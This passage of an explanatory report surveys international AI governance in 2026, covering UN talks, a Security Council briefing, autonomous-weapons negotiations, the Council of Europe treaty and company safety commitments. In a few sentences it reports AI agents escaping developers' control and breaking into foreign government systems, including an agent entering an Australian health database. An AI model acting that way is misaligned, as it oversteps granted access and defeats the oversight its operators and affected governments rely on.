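Reports of attendance differ. The Co-Chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, and the law blog EJIL: Talk! has a similar figure. The higher numbers may include people who registered but did not attend. The summary is the better source because the people who ran the meeting wrote it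 two months afterwards. Even by its count, more than four fifths of UN members sent a delegation.

The Dialogue was one of three UN events in Geneva that week. The ITU held its yearly AI for Good summit, and several agencies ran a forum on the information society. At the summit, a new commission of about 44 members met for the first time. Its members include heads of state, heads of UN agencies and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, and its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. A small country's delegation could attend AI meetings all week and still not know which of these bodies, if any, would make decisions.

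### What the Co-Chairs wrote down

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They found four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

1. AI holds great promise for development but also has wide-ranging effects on society, so countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
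2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
3. Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place for countries to meet.

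This list records what two ambassadors heard, and no government signed it, so it could include points that some delegations would have resisted in a negotiation. Few people would disagree with the first two points, and a government could accept all four without changing a law or a budget.

The most obvious gap is money. The summary mentions calls for investment in computing power and skills, but it commits nobody to pay. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for existing promises to be carried out with financing and measurable progress. Participants at a Geneva meeting of campaigners, researchers and others called finance the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

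The same participants wanted agreed red lines, meaning things AI must never do or be used for, and a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable. Neither is among the four areas of convergence. The law scholars at EJIL: Talk! also noted that many delegations called for some coordination but said very little about which forum should stop AI development from endangering peace or security. The Dialogue could hardly be that forum, because its mandate excludes military matters.

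### Who mentioned human rights

Governments' own statements are more divided over human rights than the third area of convergence suggests. The EU, Australia and Uruguay appealed to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China left out even the words "dignity" and "freedom", as EJIL: Talk! points out. A statement on behalf of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia lead, did not mention human rights either.

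Leaving human rights out of a two-minute speech does not prove that the speaker opposes them. Japan also left them out, and few people would take that as a rejection. The Group of 77 speaks for more than 130 countries with very different political systems, so its statements tend to keep to what they all want, which here is access to technology and help using it. All of these countries had also accepted the American resolution of 2024, which included a clause on human rights.

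The difference matters more when governments have to choose. If a rich country offered to finance a data centre in a poorer one on condition that the police there did not use it for mass surveillance, the EU's statement would support the condition, but the Group of 77's would give the host government no reason to accept it. Many developing countries have long objected to aid with political conditions.

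### One more session

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Assembly has not yet provided for a third. Experts at a Brookings discussion in July contrasted this with the Scientific Panel, whose members have three-year terms. The review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027 gives states an obvious occasion to extend the Dialogue.

The next co-chairs will therefore have only two days of formal meetings, and the months before them, to find the common understandings they are supposed to seek. Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), argues that the work between sessions will decide whether broad participation turns into political agreement. He says that the inclusiveness that makes any universal process legitimate also pulls it towards the lowest common denominator. He identifies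 child protection as a prominent theme in the first summary. It is a sensible place to start because hardly any government will defend AI that harms children, but for the same reason an agreement on it would be little evidence that states can settle harder questions.

### The companies go to the Security Council

The Security Council, unlike the Dialogue, can make decisions that bind every UN member. On 23 September 2026, it held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting.

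The Security Council deals with international peace and security, so France had to show that frontier AI fell within its remit. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. The same knowledge can serve peaceful research, but it gives small groups abilities that once required a state.

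This reasoning has a precedent in the Council's resolution 1540, which in 2004 obliged all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. If the Council can require every country to criminalise a terrorist's weapons laboratory, it can plausibly require them to act on AI models that would teach terrorists how to run one. France's argument is weaker for loss of control in general, since a model can escape its developers without any weapon or attacker. But loss of control comes closer to the Council's usual work when AI agents break into other countries' government systems, as Australia's prime minister said had happened there.

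Four people from outside government briefed the ambassadors, and their requests were more specific than anything in the Co-Chairs' summary. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports most of these requests.

| Speaker | What he asked for |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements that promote AI that is safe by design |
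| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing weaknesses |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to verify each other's commitments, common tests, and notice of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | More openness about incidents, such as a duty to share full records of what an agent did, and wider use of open-source AI |

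All four wanted governments or companies to share more information about incidents. This is one of the easiest requests to meet, because a country can report an accident without slowing its own research. Delangue differed from the others about the main danger, warning of an imbalance in which a few companies and countries have powerful AI and the rest do not. He considered open-source tools part of the answer, although the criminals Amodei's ban is meant to stop would also get them.

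Bengio went further than the executives. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the Council that the race between companies "is not a law of nature" and that they could slow down if they chose to. He also called for frontier developers to be required to have a licence. Many governments may agree with him, but the Panel he co-chairs is not allowed to recommend policies, and news reports identified him as its co-chair. Governments that already suspect the Panel of wanting to regulate AI can now quote his speech.

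Altman argued that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, believed the executives and said the companies were telling governments "in stark terms" that AI firms could not be left to prevent disaster by themselves. But an executive risks little by making such an appeal when he knows that the Council is unlikely to act on it.

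The Council's meeting was a briefing and ended without a binding decision. Ambassadors returned to the subject in November, when a Microsoft executive told them that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working attack, EconoTimes reported.

### Why Washington says no and Beijing says yes

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. He also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". At the Security Council a year earlier, he had rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise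 and Perils of AI*.

The administration gave its reasons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* summarises the plan's argument that international bodies tend to favour burdensome regulation, promote cultural agendas that conflict with American values, and are increasingly open to Chinese influence. The administration would rather set standards by selling American chips, models and software to as many countries as possible.

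The third complaint has some basis, since China invests heavily in UN diplomacy and can count on many votes there. But under the American alternative, a country that builds its public services on American AI accepts rules it had no part in writing, and it could lose access in another hold like the one on Fable 5. Kratsios told the Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI, but he did not offer them a role in the decisions.

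China took the opposite side at the meeting and called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. This position wins China goodwill among developing countries, and China has given up nothing for it so far. It could veto any Council decision it disliked and decline to ratify any treaty. As long as the United States blocks every serious proposal, nobody can find out whether China would let foreign inspectors into its AI companies.

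The EU's position is between the two. It supports the Panel and the Dialogue, and wants both to centre on human rights and independent science. But it already has a binding AI law, so it depends less on the UN for rules than most countries do and has reason to oppose a UN text that might conflict with that law. The Group of 77 wants the UN to do more, provided that this includes money, technology and an equal say. Its members have enough votes to pass almost any resolution in the General Assembly, but they cannot obtain data centres by passing resolutions.

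### Russia's draft divides the Assembly

These differences came to a vote in the Assembly's Second Committee in November 2026. Russia introduced a draft resolution on AI governance, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI and supported the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee, which includes all UN members, approved it by 79 votes to 57.

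Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, gives 47, while *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives 42. The higher number is more likely to be right. The total number of countries taking part would be 183 with 47 abstentions, but 178 with 42, and EconoTimes' figures for two other votes at the same meeting add up to 183 and 184.

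Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations. He accused Western states of using tricks to postpone important decisions. Russia also argued that AI must not become the monopoly of a chosen few, as Aleshin (2026) reports in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in developing the technology and making its rules.

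The opponents objected for different reasons. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance. That process is probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said that its objections were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said that the vote proved the lack of consensus.

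Human rights divided the two sides less clearly than the speeches in Geneva might suggest. The Russian draft, whose sponsors include North Korea, says that states must respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life of an AI system, according to Kommersant, and the EU voted against it. A resolution's wording alone is therefore a poor guide to what it would achieve.

Some states outside both camps made the most practical points. Mexico voted in favour but asked the others to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

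| Date | What the Assembly or its committee decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe AI | No vote needed |
| July 2024 | Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building | No vote needed |
| August 2025 | Resolution creating the Panel and the Dialogue | No vote needed |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | Russia's draft, in committee | 79 to 57, with probably 47 abstentions |

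Probably far fewer than 57 governments reject any UN role in AI, despite the November 2026 vote in the last row. European countries had voted for the Panel's members in February, then voted against a draft supporting the same Panel in November. They still supported the Panel but objected to the draft's text and timing, and many of them are reluctant to support anything Russia sponsors while it is at war with Ukraine.

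The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, and no report of a vote had appeared by 5 December. The same countries vote there, so it will probably pass. Abstentions do not count, so a resolution can pass with the support of 79 of the 193 members. That would be a diplomatic success for Russia, but 57 countries, including most of the rich ones, have opposed the recommendation, so it is unlikely to raise the money its supporters want.

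### Has any of this changed what states do?

The UN has produced a lot on AI in under three years. For example, on 31 August 2026 the General Assembly created an International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, to be observed annually from 2027. Tajikistan proposed it, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution*. It is much harder to name a government that has acted differently because of a UN resolution or meeting on AI.

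Capacity-building, which most governments say they want, is the most promising place to look for such an outcome. Chinese companies have helped developing countries by publishing open-weight models, and experts at the Brookings discussion thought this had done more for capacity than China's diplomatic commitments had. China's resolution deserves little credit for these releases, because they began before the Assembly adopted it and the companies have commercial reasons to continue.

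In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's yearly debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The UN's meetings may have contributed to the increase, but ChatGPT and that summer's agent attacks would have led speakers to mention AI anyway. Nobody has traced a prevented fraud, cyberattack or accident to a UN decision on AI.

Defenders of the UN can reply that a forum has to exist before it can decide anything. The Assembly created the Dialogue only in August 2025, and the first session fulfilled its mandate, which was to let countries talk. Several experts at the Brookings discussion saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of developing countries to shape global AI governance. One compared the UN to an orchestra conductor because it coordinates the work of other institutions. On this view, it is unreasonable to blame the Dialogue for producing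 no rules in 2026, when it had only just begun to meet.

This is a fair defence of the first session, but it weakens with each session that produces only a summary. The Dialogue also lacks a parliament's power to pass laws, and governments can use talks to look busy while they avoid a decision. The same experts doubted that the Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models.

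A shared definition of an AI incident would be a good test for the May 2027 session. All four speakers at the Security Council wanted better information about incidents, and a definition would not create a regulator that Washington could object to. Governments could then write the definition into their own reporting rules, and outsiders could check whether they had. An easier test will come before the session, when donors decide whether to pay for delegates from countries like Zambia to attend.

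## Why have UN talks on autonomous weapons not produced a treaty?

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons are a better test of whether it can make binding rules on AI than the new Global Dialogue, because the weapons talks have gone on much longer. Governments agreed in 2013 to start them, and in November 2026 gave themselves until 2028 to finish.

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A drone that a pilot steers onto a tank is not autonomous, but one that a soldier sends over a forest to destroy any tank it recognises is. The soldier does not know in advance exactly what it will hit. Critics fear that such a weapon will mistake a school bus for an army truck and that nobody will be held responsible for the deaths. But since about 1980 navies have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and few governments want to ban those.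 Supporters of a treaty therefore usually propose to ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions for the rest.

### From guiding principles to a draft

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 that has 128 parties. The convention is a framework whose rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, each binding only the states that accept it. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people. They adopted their most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, in 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text by objecting.

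Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and in December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. These affirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, but do not prohibit anything. At the next Review Conference, in December 2021, the parties again failed to agree on negotiating a treaty.

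Two years later the parties told the experts to draft the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group had until the end of 2026 but was supposed to finish a year earlier if possible, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. The experts met formally for only 30 days in three years. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

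The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, requires human judgement and control, and lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable. In den Bosch calls it "a monumental result" in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting. The report was not binding, but it still had to be softened before everyone would accept it. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

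### Four votes in New York

While the experts worked in Geneva, the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons every year. These are the counts from its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
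| 2025 | Finished elements, "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | Negotiations on "an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support for the resolutions barely changed as their requests became more demanding. But the United States, which voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against those of 2025 and 2026, as did Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because "an instrument" could be a set of voluntary guidelines. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that during the Review Conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. That is still a large majority if most of them are among the CCW's 128 parties. But the 2026 resolution asked the CCW to open the negotiations, and any single opponent that belongs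 to the convention could block them there.

### What happened to the word "negotiate"

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028.

Russia objected on the first day to observers taking part, including the EU and campaign groups, and the discussions moved into an informal format, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Negotiators bargained over the mandate behind closed doors. The most detailed account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), is by Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

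| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to restate existing law |
| Saturday, 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
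| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions are gone |

The conference agreed that experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and that the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it less favorably, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

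Some news reports blame only Russia for the collapse of the talks, while others blame both Russia and the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report in which diplomats said that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. The United States still wanted that text to be non-binding, and it had proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. The Guardian reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, although it listed European states among those willing to accept a new protocol. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and several American allies may have been glad to avoid negotiations.

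### How one state can outvote 127

Consensus among 128 parties would be hard even without a determined opponent. If each party had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others, the text would pass about 28 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 128).

The states that have invested most in a weapon have the most reason to object to a ban, because they have the most to lose, and the consensus rule gives each of them a veto. If talks fail, existing law stays in place, which is what Russia says it wants, so the other states could win its agreement only with a text it liked at least as much. The majority gave up the protocol, then the promise of binding provisions, then the prohibitions, and Russia had to give up almost nothing in return.

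The majority could also have vetoed the mandate. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". But refusing would probably have left the expert group without a mandate, and the treaty's supporters had no other negotiation ready to join. Some negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that the deal was better than nothing.

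Russia had reason to fight hard against a new protocol even though it could have declined to join. A protocol that most of the world accepted would still make the weapons harder to defend in public, and other states could cite it as the standard of decent conduct. Russia, which would have no veto in most other forums, also told the September meeting that discussing the subject anywhere else would be counterproductive.

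The consensus rule does not always prevent agreement. States agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, when no army depended on them. Some armies did depend on mines that destroy vehicles, and United Nations records show that in 2006 Austria's delegate regretted that the parties had no new protocol on these mines after five years of intensive work. The rule seems to block agreement mainly when a weapon is valuable to a state that can use its veto.

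### Definitions, battlefields and software

The parties had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons by September 2026, but the talks still failed in November, with the parties divided over whether to negotiate. Disputed definitions therefore explain less of the delay than they once seemed to, although governments spent years arguing over them and some of the difficulty is real. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. On that wording, a program that proposes targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer spends only seconds on each one. Russia and the United States may have accepted the description only because it had no legal force, in which case the argument about definitions will return as soon as a binding text is near.

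The talks had stalled before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the war has made agreement harder. Both armies rely on drones, and software that finds its own target keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link to the pilot. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently were already in use in some conflict zones, though not yet widely. A state at war is unlikely to give up a weapon that its enemy is about to field. Still, the Guardian listed Ukraine among the countries willing to accept a protocol. Ukraine risked little by this, since Russia was certain to object, but its willingness suggests that a government fighting with drones can still support rules for them.

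Checking compliance would also be difficult. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting, which a soldier could change after the inspector leaves. This is a serious problem for a treaty meant to prevent an arms race. It explains less about why the CCW talks have not produced a treaty, because the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers without creating any inspectors. When Russia explained its position in September, it argued that existing law was enough, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. It did not mention verification.

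Russia's legal argument deserves an answer on its merits. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target, whatever technology they use. A precise autonomous weapon might well kill fewer bystanders than a tired gunner. Austria replied that without common rules, each country will interpret existing law in its own way. That seems right, because the law relies on a commander's ability to judge an attack but doesn't specify how much the commander must know about what the machine will do. Still, a government can sincerely hold Russia's view, and supporters of a treaty would have to persuade it rather than outmanoeuvre it.

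### The landmine route

States have got around the consensus rule before. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to limit landmines, and Canada then invited every willing government to negotiate a complete ban on those designed to kill people. More than 120 countries signed it in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It opened talks in February 2007, and the participants adopted a treaty in May 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out of both treaties.

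Speed was one advantage of this route. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, as they did with that one.

Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. Some of this decline would have happened without the treaty, because wars had ended in several of the most heavily mined countries, so clearance teams could work there.

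The effect on non-members is harder to establish. In 2014 the United States, which had not joined the landmine treaty, promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. President Trump cancelled that policy in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine. The treaty may have encouraged American restraint, but Congress had stopped exports of these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. The record on cluster munitions is similar. Textron, the last American company making them, said in 2016 that it would stop, citing weak orders and the political difficulty of getting foreign sales approved. But from 2023 the United States sent old stocks to Ukraine. Russia, also outside both treaties, has used both weapons there on a large scale.

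The treaties banning cluster munitions and landmines have since lost support among members that border Russia, a dangerous neighbour that never joined either treaty. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition treaty took effect in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, and all five said they needed to deter Russia. Ukraine told the UN in 2025 that it was suspending its membership of the landmine treaty, which the treaty does not allow. Most members are far from Russia and have stayed, so the treaties have not collapsed.

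### Would a treaty bind the wrong states?

Those withdrawals support the main objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons made outside the CCW. Such a treaty would bind Austria and Panama, which were never likely to build many of these weapons, but not Russia, Israel or the United States. It might also weaken countries that comply against enemies that do not. The comparison with landmines is probably too optimistic, because great powers could do without mines fairly easily, while many generals expect autonomy to decide future wars.

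Supporters can reply that a treaty also affects those who supply the weapons. Drones need chips, cameras and engines from many countries, and members could ban exports of parts for forbidden weapons. Members' banks might refuse to lend to the manufacturers, and their armies would have to ask whether an American operation would use forbidden weapons before joining it. These measures would not stop Russia soon, but they could make the weapons more expensive and less respectable. The treaty would also give members a common answer to the questions that existing law leaves open.

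The arms trade treaty is a closer UN precedent for autonomous weapons. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could also go to the General Assembly, and their first draft could be the elements that the experts have already agreed on. Russia has never joined the arms trade treaty and would presumably stay out of this one too.

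Much would depend on China, which makes most of the world's small drones. The Guardian listed it among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol, and Xi Jinping discussed human control of such weapons with Trump that same week. As long as negotiations need Russia's consent, China can express support without risk. If it were invited to talks that no single state could block, it would have to decide whether to join.

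## What have agreements outside the UN achieved?

Governments that could not get a landmine ban through a consensus forum negotiated one elsewhere, and many have also taken their plans for AI to other forums. Outside the UN, they have written a human rights treaty, several sets of voluntary principles, four summit declarations and the founding agreement of a new organisation in Shanghai. Most of these texts require little of their signatories. Only two would create legal duties, and neither was in force according to the latest records, from October and November 2026.

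### A human rights treaty with large gaps

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is so far the only treaty that sets out what governments must do about AI used on their own territory. It requires them to ensure that people whose rights an AI system may seriously affect can get enough information to contest its decisions and can complain to an authority. Governments must also have the risks of AI systems assessed before and during use, and consider whether some uses should be banned.

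These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, each government chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025) points out in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* that the treaty's official explanatory report accepts voluntary measures under the second option. A government could respond to biased hiring software with a code of conduct that employers are free to ignore, and argue that it had done its duty. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that this lack of clarity could defeat the treaty's purpose, since private companies build and run so much AI.

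The first drafts were stronger because they covered private companies directly and gave individuals specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. The July 2023 draft omitted both provisions. Campaign groups blamed the United States, which took part in the talks without being a Council of Europe member. But Stoyanova notes that governments' positions remain confidential, so outsiders cannot prove who asked for the changes.

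Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. It would normally cover a face recognition system run by the police, but might not cover the same system if an intelligence agency ran it. Research on unreleased AI is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. That exception might matter after the escapes of 2026. In one of them, according to the Center on International Cooperation, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics.

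No court enforces the treaty. Within two years of joining, and regularly after that, governments must report on what they have done to carry it out. They must also give independent national bodies the power to oversee compliance. If two governments disagree about what the treaty means, they negotiate. Any government can leave with about three months' notice.

The total of 21 signatures understates support for the treaty, because the 27 EU countries, all members of the Council of Europe, have left it to the EU, which signed and ratified for itself. Of the other 19 members, 15 have signed, and only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. The remaining signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Ratification has been the weaker part. The treaty needs three ratifications from member states, and the EU's does not count towards them because the EU is not a member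 state. Even if enough member states had ratified in the first days of December 2026, the treaty would not have taken effect before April 2027.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not in force, so nobody can measure its effect. It might eventually matter most in court. Stoyanova expects the European Court of Human Rights, which often consults other Council of Europe treaties, to use the treaty's principles when it interprets existing human rights law. The court's judgments bind all 46 member states, including those that never sign the AI treaty, but not the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based.

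### Principles and questionnaires

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation asks governments to promote AI that is fair, transparent, secure and accountable, and to invest in research and skills. Within weeks, the G20, which includes China and Russia, adopted principles drawn from it. By 2023 the OECD had listed more than 930 AI policies in 71 jurisdictions, but most of those governments would have written AI policies without the Recommendation.

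The OECD's influence on how AI is defined is easier to trace. It revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the Council of Europe's treaty repeats that definition almost word for word. The definition in the EU AI Act is also very close. The OECD could not compel either body to follow it. The result is modest but useful, because companies do not have to work out separately for each body whether their products count as AI.

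The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, addressed developers more directly through its Hiroshima AI Process. In October 2023 it published a code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. The code asks them to test their systems, report what the systems can and cannot do, protect them against theft and help users recognise AI-made content. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, in which organisations answer a long questionnaire about how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

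Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Many of the others were Japanese. The OECD's review of their answers found that large companies tended to use more advanced tests, and that few other organisations had working tools for marking AI-made content. The answers can help a customer or journalist compare two firms, but they cannot show whether a firm changed anything to give a better answer.

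Political interest seems to have faded. Tanner and colleagues report that officials updated the framework in May 2026, but that the G7 leaders did not mention it in their texts from Évian in June. The leaders' AI commitments there dealt mainly with children. They included chatbots that adapt their language to a young user's age and joint measures against AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

### Four summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

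Britain started the series of AI summits in November 2023 because it wanted governments to discuss the most dangerous systems before anyone built them. Later hosts widened the subject to include jobs, energy and development.

| Summit | Who supported the main declaration | What else came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | The International AI Safety Report |
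| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; China did not sign | Company safety commitments and a plan for a network of safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | A fund for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two organisations | Voluntary projects, such as pooling research capacity |

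The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris declaration. Vice President Vance attacked heavy regulation in his speech there. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and avoided hard questions about national security. That complaint was fair, since the declaration called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe without assigning anyone a task.

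A year later, the American and Chinese governments both supported the New Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported criticism that it was too generic to protect the public. The American government had not become more willing to accept international rules since Paris, so the simplest explanation for its signature is that the declaration contained nothing it objected to.

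The summit declarations probably changed little. The summits achieved more by giving officials and companies a deadline, and the clearest evidence of this is the promises that companies made in Seoul.

### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. They were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025.

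Twelve companies did so, though xAI's framework was only a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, so those can't be credited to the summit. The other nine published theirs afterwards, and most of them, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so in the last few days before Paris. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline. In this case, an international promise seems to have changed what the slower companies did, which is the kind of effect researchers on environmental agreements recommend looking for.

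The twelve frameworks fall well short of risk management standards in industries where accidents can kill people. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn from those industries, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or say which model abilities would make them pause development.

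These criteria require more than the Seoul text did, so a score of 35 percent does not mean that a company broke two thirds of its promises. But the missing thresholds matter, because unless a company clearly defines which risks are intolerable, outsiders cannot tell when it has broken its most important promise, to hold back any model with such risks.

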